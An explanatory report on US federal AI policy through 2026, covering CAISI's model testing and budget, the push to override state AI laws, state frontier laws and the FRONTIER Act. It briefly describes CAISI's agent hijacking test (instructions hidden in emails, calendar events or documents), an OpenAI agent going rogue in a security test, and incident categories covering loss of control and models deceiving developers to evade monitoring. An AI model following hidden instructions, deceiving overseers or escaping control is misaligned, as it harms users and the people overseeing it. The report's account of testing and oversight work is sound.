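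Some of this work requires classified information. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a classifier to flag conversations about making such weapons. Anthropic could not have judged alone which questions were dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

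Other projects pay outsiders to build defenses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that repair software without human help. In the August 2025 final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. The teams' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

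The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. The institute was to test models and write guidance on risks ranging from weapons to AI-generated fakes. Its work included national security before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it set up a group with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to test models for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

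Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He kept its voluntary testing of US models and told it to evaluate foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and to oppose foreign rules that burden US companies. The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change in federal policy as a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

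CAISI's plans for 2027 cover cyber, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and general AI progress. They don't list the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, which Biden's order had covered. According to NIST, CAISI also supports the evaluation of models that federal agencies are considering buying, under an agreement with the General Services Administration.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That fall the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

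In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics told ABC News that political staff might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the center more money and influence.

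Both are possible, but the money is unlikely to come from Kratsios's office, whose entire annual budget is $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The worry about independence is greater because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot notice a change in its methods or results.

### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, is a good example of what CAISI can do. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. At least one, a software engineering test called PortBench, was held out, which means developers could not train their models on its questions.

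CAISI combined the results into one score and compared it with those of earlier US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so CAISI put it eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, about 200 points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

According to Digital Today, a model with a 200-point lead is three times more likely to solve a task. This presumably refers to the odds, since a 50% success rate can't triple. If the weaker model solves half the tasks (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger one solves three quarters (odds of 3 to 1).

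DeepSeek's own report had made V4 look competitive with the best US models. CAISI's results differed largely because of the choice of tests. V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out, including a set of abstract puzzles, a hacking test and PortBench. DeepSeek may have reported only its better results, or trained the model on material resembling the public tests. In either case, CAISI gave buyers and officials information they could not have got from DeepSeek.

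CAISI also compared DeepSeek V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found that met its criteria for similar ability and price. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of the seven benchmarks used, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Seven months earlier, NIST had reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US ones on cost as well as performance. CAISI's willingness to report the change is some evidence that its tests were honest.

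Chinese models can lag US models by less in hacking, the area that matters most, than they do on average. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but was similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was out by June, so it was at most about four months behind in hacking. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then did better. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps of turning a software flaw into a working attack (CAISI).

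CAISI also tests whether foreign models are safe to use. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators hide malicious instructions in something an AI agent will read, to see whether the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. It chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using a separate set of examples to find the most effective one for each case, as a real attacker might. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models but worse than closed US ones.

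A hospital can use these evaluations to avoid a vulnerable model, and officials can use them to estimate roughly how long defenders have before an attack ability becomes freely available. The evaluations do not stop a foreign government from using the model.

### Five directives without new money

Only Congress can appropriate money, so a president who orders new research has to fund it from existing budgets or ask Congress for more. Both administrations have issued long lists of instructions under this constraint.

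| Directive | Main instructions on research and testing | New money |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | The AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release; the NSA to run classified cyber tests; the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI to test US and Chinese models; DARPA to lead research on understanding and controlling AI; agencies to set standards for high-security data centers | None, but it is the stated basis for CAISI's 2027 budget request |
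| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | The White House budget office to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | None |
| NSPM-11, June 5, 2026 | Defense and intelligence agencies to help companies secure their models, plan secure computing sites and a test range, and write standard tests | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4, 2026 | A task force to coordinate federal work on AI | None announced |

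Biden's memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main federal contact for developers who wanted their models tested. It also told intelligence officials to give more attention to foreign spying on US AI companies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarizes the memorandum's aims as safe development, use of AI for national security, and international governance.

Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention CAISI, and its addressees do not include the commerce secretary. It assigns the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard tests for national security systems. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also wants the NSA to lead national security evaluations of frontier models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse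 and colleagues, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for this, since the NSA has more expertise in hacking and better access to intelligence. But the government needs CAISI's work as well as the NSA's, because CAISI's unclassified work reaches people the NSA's usually doesn't, such as a company deciding whether to build a product on a Chinese model.

On protecting models, NSPM-11 is more practical than Biden's memorandum. It gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. These could include threat intelligence, employee vetting, better physical security at data centers, and joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". NSPM-11 specifically mentions distillation attacks, and it also orders research on making AI reliable and controllable. But everything in it is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it doesn't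 specify an amount.

The grant provision in Executive Order 14409 commits the government to even less. The order, as published on the White House website, gave the budget office 30 days to determine whether any existing grant program had "available and relevant funding" for developers of AI that detects vulnerabilities. The office could have concluded that none did. If it did find money, another applicant for the same grants would presumably lose it.

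The October task force has influential members but no announced budget. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It could help settle the disputes between agencies that slowed the June order, but testing also requires money for testers and computing power.

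### What Congress provided and what Trump requested

Most of the public figures are in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No separate figure | Up to 10 | 27 |
| All NIST work on AI, including CAISI | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| NIST quantum research | 62 | 90 | 62 |
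| NIST biotechnology research | 41 | 57 | 38 |
| NIST laboratory programs, including the rows above | 857 | 844 | 729 |
| NIST total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 |
| White House science office | 8 | 8 | 8 |

CAISI's funding has barely changed since its first year. Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. Biden asked for about $50 million for 2025 but did not get it. For 2026, Congress again set a ceiling of $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ.

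Trump's 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding. NIST puts the current base at $11 million and asks for another $16 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of US and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The plan would add 34 positions to NIST's existing 93 for AI, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, rather than the $27 million implied by NIST's figures.

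NIST proposes to measure success by the number of evaluations CAISI publishes. The target is eight in 2027 and 12 by 2029 with the extra money, or four and five without it. This is an odd measure because officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports. It also excludes CAISI's confidential tests of unreleased models, which may be its most valuable work.

The rest of NIST would shrink. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, but two thirds of that drop comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added for 2026, so it overstates the cut to ongoing work. Laboratory programs would still lose 14%. The cut of about a third to biotechnology is hard to reconcile with the government's concern about AI and biological weapons, because judging whether a model's biological advice would work requires people who understand the laboratory methods.

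The largest proposed cut is to cyber defense, with CISA losing about $707 million, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That is 44 times the proposed increase for CAISI. The White House budget office says the cut "refocuses CISA on its core mission" and accuses the agency of having worked on censorship instead (MeriTalk). Yet two months after the administration proposed the cut, Trump used his June order to direct CISA to expand AI-enabled defenses and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get them.

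Congress may reject much of this, as it did the year before. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* notes that lawmakers largely preserved core research funding for 2026 and that the new request repeated or deepened many of the same cuts. Trump requested $3.9 billion for 2026 for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university computer science research, and Congress provided $8.75 billion.

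The House bill for 2027 would provide less money for NIST's laboratories. The June 2026 version included $725 million for them, slightly below Trump's request, though it kept a $175 million program for small manufacturers that Trump wanted to end. Funding for export enforcement has fared better than funding for testing. BIS received $235 million for 2026, a 25% increase, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

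### Ten million dollars against foreign intelligence services

CAISI has had $10 million for a year of testing. RAND's scale of threats to model weights puts the cost of a single routine operation by a leading intelligence service at about the same amount. CAISI's entire $10 million would buy fewer than 300 H100 chips at their release price. Britain's equivalent institute has about eight times as much money, according to ABC News, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers.

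Comparing CAISI's budget with a spy agency's slightly understates the US government's effort, because CAISI is only the visible part of it. The NSA's AI Security Center does related work, and the Defense and Energy Departments pay for some of the rest. Much of that spending is secret, so nobody outside the government can add up the total. But only the public part informs businesses, states and researchers, and it is very small.

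Supporters of more public funding mainly cite national security and the need for independent testing. In a letter to appropriators, House members (2026) called full funding for NIST's work on testing, security and interpretability critical to keeping the US lead in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

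One argument for leaving the work to companies is that they have most of the money, computing power and expertise. The research scientists in CAISI's request would earn between $144,000 and $169,000 a year, far less than a leading developer pays. Another argument is that taxpayers shouldn't pay for security that companies would buy anyway. Trump's September accord follows this reasoning by relying on what he called "tremendous self-policing".

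This is a good argument against subsidizing ordinary company security. It doesn't apply to the tests in this section that depend on classified knowledge, or to assessments of Chinese models, because buyers couldn't trust US developers to assess their own competitors. It is also weak for defenses against theft by the most capable governments, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. NSPM-11 reflects this point in its reference to research that companies cannot undertake alone.

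Companies could pay for some of the public work without controlling it. In June, for example, Anthropic promised computing power for joint research. But a tester that depends on gifts from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient. A fee set by law would be better, as would a larger appropriation, since the sums are small by federal standards.

The request for CAISI is therefore sensible, but too low if the threat is as serious as the administration says. At $27 million, the center would still have about a third of its British counterpart's budget. The shortfall in protection is more serious. The planned increase for CAISI pays for testing and published evaluations, not for research on securing model weights, and the NSPM-11 partnerships have no public budget. Cutting CISA at the same time makes it harder for hospitals and utilities to fix their systems in the few months before Chinese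 open models reach the same hacking ability.

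## Deregulation and the override of state AI laws

Trump's September 2026 accord left most AI safety work to the companies. His administration has also tried to stop rules from slowing them down by repealing federal requirements, pressing states to drop theirs, and speeding up permits for data centers and power plants. Congress had never imposed duties on frontier developers, so there was little federal regulation to repeal, and state laws became the main target.

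### Repealing federal rules

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, so Trump told three White House advisers to review all of those actions. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office also had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, still required agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. The order changed almost nothing for frontier developers beyond the revocation itself, because BIS had never finished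 its permanent reporting rule.

The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. It contains recommendations to agencies and does not bind companies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the items meant to remove or block rules:

- The president's science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold back AI.
- The budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.
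- The FTC would review its final orders and consent decrees, as well as its Biden-era investigations, for any that unduly burden AI.
- NIST would delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risk.
- Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would set up "sandboxes", where companies could try out AI tools quickly if they shared the results.
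- Commerce would drop extra policy requirements from its subsidies for chip factories.
- Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would check whether state rules interfered with its own work.

The science office asked the public its question in September 2025. In December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, citing the plan as one reason. The FTC had accused the company of selling an AI tool that could write fake reviews.

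Most of these items do more for businesses that use AI than for companies that build frontier models. A company selling an AI diagnostic tool to hospitals may need federal approval, but OpenAI needs no federal license to train a general-purpose model.

### Faster permits for data centers and power

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. These actions can include granting a permit, lending money or leasing land. A full study often takes two years or more, and opponents can sue over its quality.

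The Action Plan proposed that agencies exclude from environmental review the types of data center work that normally do little environmental harm. More projects would get a coordinated federal review with a public timetable. A nationwide permit could let developers fill wetlands without notifying the government first. Agencies would also offer federal land for data centers and their power plants.

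On the day he released the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to carry out much of this. The order also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Biden had also wanted data centers on federal land, but with conditions that included new clean power and strong security. Trump's order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 H100s. It also presumes that federal aid does not by itself trigger an environmental study if the aid covers less than half of a project's cost.

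The Energy Department also chose four of its own sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said that developers could start building the non-polluting parts of a project before getting an air permit. It then set up a group to advise companies on data center permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

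These measures probably save the most time for projects on federal land, near wetlands or with their own gas turbines. Most large data centers are on private land, and faster federal permits do little about local zoning, state utility regulation or the wait for a grid connection, which can take years.

The plan also called for keeping old power plants open. In May 2025, the Energy Department had already used its emergency authority to order a Michigan coal plant not to close, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September 2025. Electricity customers will have to pay most of it.

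### Congress declines to block state laws

A federal statute is the surest way to override state law. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but every provision has to be mainly about money. Republican Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. His version would have withheld all the money in one large program from any state with laws restricting AI, according to a Broadband Breakfast report on longform.social. Later drafts put only $500 million of new money at risk, and a final compromise shortened the ban to five years. That deal collapsed when Tennessee Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support over protections for children and musicians.

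On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Republican leaders then tried to attach a ban to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws days later.

### The December 2025 order, part by part

Trump justified Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), by arguing that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for startups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard instead, and gave agencies the following tasks.

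| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Set up in January; the department has backed xAI in two cases |
| Commerce: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still unpublished on April 24 |
| Commerce: deny some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Missed; in September, Commerce put off guidance on most uses of the money |
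| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1 |
| FCC: consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Must start within 90 days of the list | Dependent on the list |
| White House advisers: recommend a law to Congress | None | Four-page framework in March |

Much of the order depends on Commerce's list. The broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) quotes a White House official promising more progress in the following months.

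#### Two lawsuits

The Justice Department has not said whether its work with xAI belongs to the task force. (A second task force, which it announced in November 2026, deals with misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

The first case concerned a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in results between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination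 meant to increase diversity.

Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the new version drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, and a court paused enforcement of the old one. The administration got much of what it wanted, but the lawsuit was not the only reason for the change. Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it.

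The second case concerned Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before that date, and the department filed in its support (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, which he described as passed "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

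The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the free-speech question is still open. The case was a strange one for the department to join, since the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

#### Grant conditions

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021. It has $42.45 billion, of which about $21 billion is going into building networks, according to S&P Global. Trump told Commerce to deny states with laws on the list "non-deployment" money, meaning money for anything except building networks.

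It is not yet clear how much such money there will be. In September 2026 the NTIA, which runs the program, decided to spend part of the remaining $21 billion on homes and businesses that the first round had missed. An expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) estimated the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave at least $11.7 billion. The NTIA will write rules for other uses once it has a better idea of that cost. The new round's three steps could take 277 days, or until June 2027, and until then states will not know how much money an AI law might cost them.

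The NTIA has already used a similar condition against state broadband rules. It offered California $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses. In return, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), the state would have to stop enforcing its broadband laws for 14 years against any provider that received the money. These laws include its net neutrality law, which stops providers from slowing down particular websites. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California took the money but disputed the condition. If the condition survives the dispute, the administration will have a tested model for conditions on state AI laws. Trump's order already asks agencies whether they can make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.

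#### The FTC's theory

Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers. Suppose a state's discrimination law leads a developer to adjust a hiring tool so that different groups get similar scores, but the developer still advertises the tool as accurate. The FTC (2026) considers this deceptive and argues that a state cannot require what federal law forbids. It named Colorado's law as an example, although Colorado had already revised that law (*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, Arnold & Porter law firm, 2026).

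A simple answer to this theory is that the developer could comply with both laws by telling customers about the adjustment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left alone (EFF (2026)). The theory also covers only laws that change what a model tells its users, which a requirement to publish a safety plan does not do.

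#### The framework for Congress

Trump barred his advisers from recommending that Congress override lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how states buy and use AI themselves. These named exceptions do not include catastrophic risk from frontier models, though the advisers could add others. The limits apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force.

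In March 2026, the White House released a framework urging Congress to override state laws that conflict with its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Axios describes the framework as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. In June, a draft House bill proposed a three-year bar on state laws aimed at AI model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Prominent members of both parties attacked the bill.

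#### Did the order discourage the states?

States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. Legislators, including Republicans, introduced even more bills in 2026, and by the middle of the year 29 states had enacted AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without much reducing the total number of laws.

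The White House's private lobbying of state legislators may have been more effective than the order. In February 2026 the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill stalled. Axios reports that the White House also intervened in other Republican-led states to change bills it disliked.

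### What the state frontier laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of these laws. It covers developers that have used, or started to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They have to:

- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
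- protect employees who report serious dangers.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation.

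New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. As amended in 2026, the act largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in 2026, and in mid-June it was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill builds on the other two laws and adds an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own policies. ABC News reports that analysts see this as a step toward holding developers more accountable.

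The California law partly overlaps with Biden's reporting requirement, but it makes much of the information public. Neither California nor New York gives officials the power to stop a release. A developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it, which limits what the Illinois audit would add.

### Can a president override state law alone?

Overriding state AI laws takes a federal statute or a rule made under one, so Trump's executive order left every state AI law as binding as before. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized headlines that suggested otherwise. Trump can send lawyers to challenge those laws in court, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) sets out the arguments they might use.

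Trump's order first suggests that some state laws interfere with trade between states, which courts have long treated as unconstitutional even where Congress has not acted. This argument has been weak since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all the farmers affected were elsewhere. That law applied equally to local and outside farmers, and California's frontier AI law also treats local and outside companies the same.

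The second argument is that existing federal rules already override state laws. The administration's deregulation undermines this argument because there are hardly any federal rules on frontier models for a state law to conflict with. The FCC had this problem after it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017 and tried to stop states from passing their own. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state rules because it had given up the legal authority to do so. California's net neutrality law survived and is now a target of the grant condition.

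Free speech is probably a better argument against the frontier laws, since they require companies to publish information. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech. Courts are more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date of an incident. A company's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly opinion, so a requirement to publish it is more vulnerable.

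Grant conditions have a separate weakness, which is that Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband program. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal money for states if it states them clearly, they relate to the purpose of the money, and they are not coercive. Trump's order allows for this difficulty by denying funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

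### Do differing state rules cost much?

There is little direct evidence on what state AI laws cost. A common comparison is with state privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single federal privacy law, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But the estimate assumed that every state would pass one, and privacy laws affect any business that keeps customer records, while the state frontier AI laws apply to perhaps a dozen companies.

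The cost also depends on how different the laws are. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well, and one safety plan can serve both states. If each law still required ten extra employees at $300,000 a year each, three laws would cost $9 million a year, or under 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Fifty laws with no overlap would cost $150 million, or 30%. So far states have mostly copied California, but the administration's objection would be serious if many of them wrote conflicting frontier laws.

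The California law's revenue threshold exempts startups, the order's main example of who suffers, from the law's heaviest duties. Startups have a better case against laws like Colorado's original one, which applied to many ordinary businesses that built or used AI.

In the order itself, Trump credits federal policy with "trillions of dollars of investments across the country". That investment came while states were passing more AI laws than ever, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. This doesn't prove that state laws had no effect, since investment might have been higher without them and most of them are recent. But if they were driving away investment on a large scale, some sign of it should be visible by now.

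A stronger argument for a single rule is that developers will not build a separate model for each state, so California's legislators partly decide policy for people who cannot vote for them. Weapons risks and foreign theft are also national problems, and states cannot run classified tests. These are good reasons for Congress to replace the state laws with a federal one. Blocking the state laws without replacing them would leave frontier developers with no general legal duty to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework in September 2026 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

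## Bills to put frontier AI oversight into statute

House members had already written a detailed federal framework when the attorneys general asked Congress for one in September 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members of each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill would impose the first general federal duties on frontier developers. It went to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

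Days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents went rogue during a security test. Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited the case in a statement as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Two higher tiers depend on the finances of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

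| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

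A developer with $2 billion in revenue that spent $12 billion on AI development over the three years would meet the top tier's spending test but not its revenue test. A company must meet both, so this one would count as large but not very large. An auditor would check each year whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but no licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

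Spending alone would be a better test of whether a developer counts as large, because revenue is a poor guide to danger. A startup that spent $12 billion without selling anything would not count as large, though its models could be as capable as anyone's. It could also afford an assessment, so it would not need the exemption that the revenue test presumably exists to give young companies.

Officials could raise the bill's computing and financial thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. The bill directs officials to take better algorithms into account, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

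### Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unpublished weights, and chooses whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill defines catastrophe much as California does. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a developer could not comply just by publishing a weak plan and following it.

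The auditor conducting the yearly audit could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay could not depend on its findings. The developer would publish the audit report with sensitive details removed. It would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. To register, it would have to disclose its main owners and pay a fee, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration.

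Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
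- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI would probably have had to report its July incident if the model was above the compute threshold, because the reporting duty also covers models used internally. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent it eventually stopped was never out of control.

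Publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. Developers could still publish the weights, but they would have to disclose the results of any risk assessment made under their framework.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a developer that was a month late with its audit could owe about $30 million. The US attorney general would have to sue to collect. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could also sue, unless the federal government was already suing over the same violation.

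Compliance costs look modest for companies of this size. A developer that barely qualifies as large spends about $333 million a year on AI development. If audits and extra staff cost $10 million a year, they would take up 3% of that budget. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more.

### Licensed independent verifiers

The bill's most unusual feature is the independent verification organization, a private body that Commerce licenses to assess the largest developers. An auditor asks whether a company followed its framework, while a verifier also asks whether the framework is adequate. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would then report at least every six months:

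1. The verifier sends its findings and recommended fixes to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends Commerce the main findings and the opinion, and publishes an edited version of the report.

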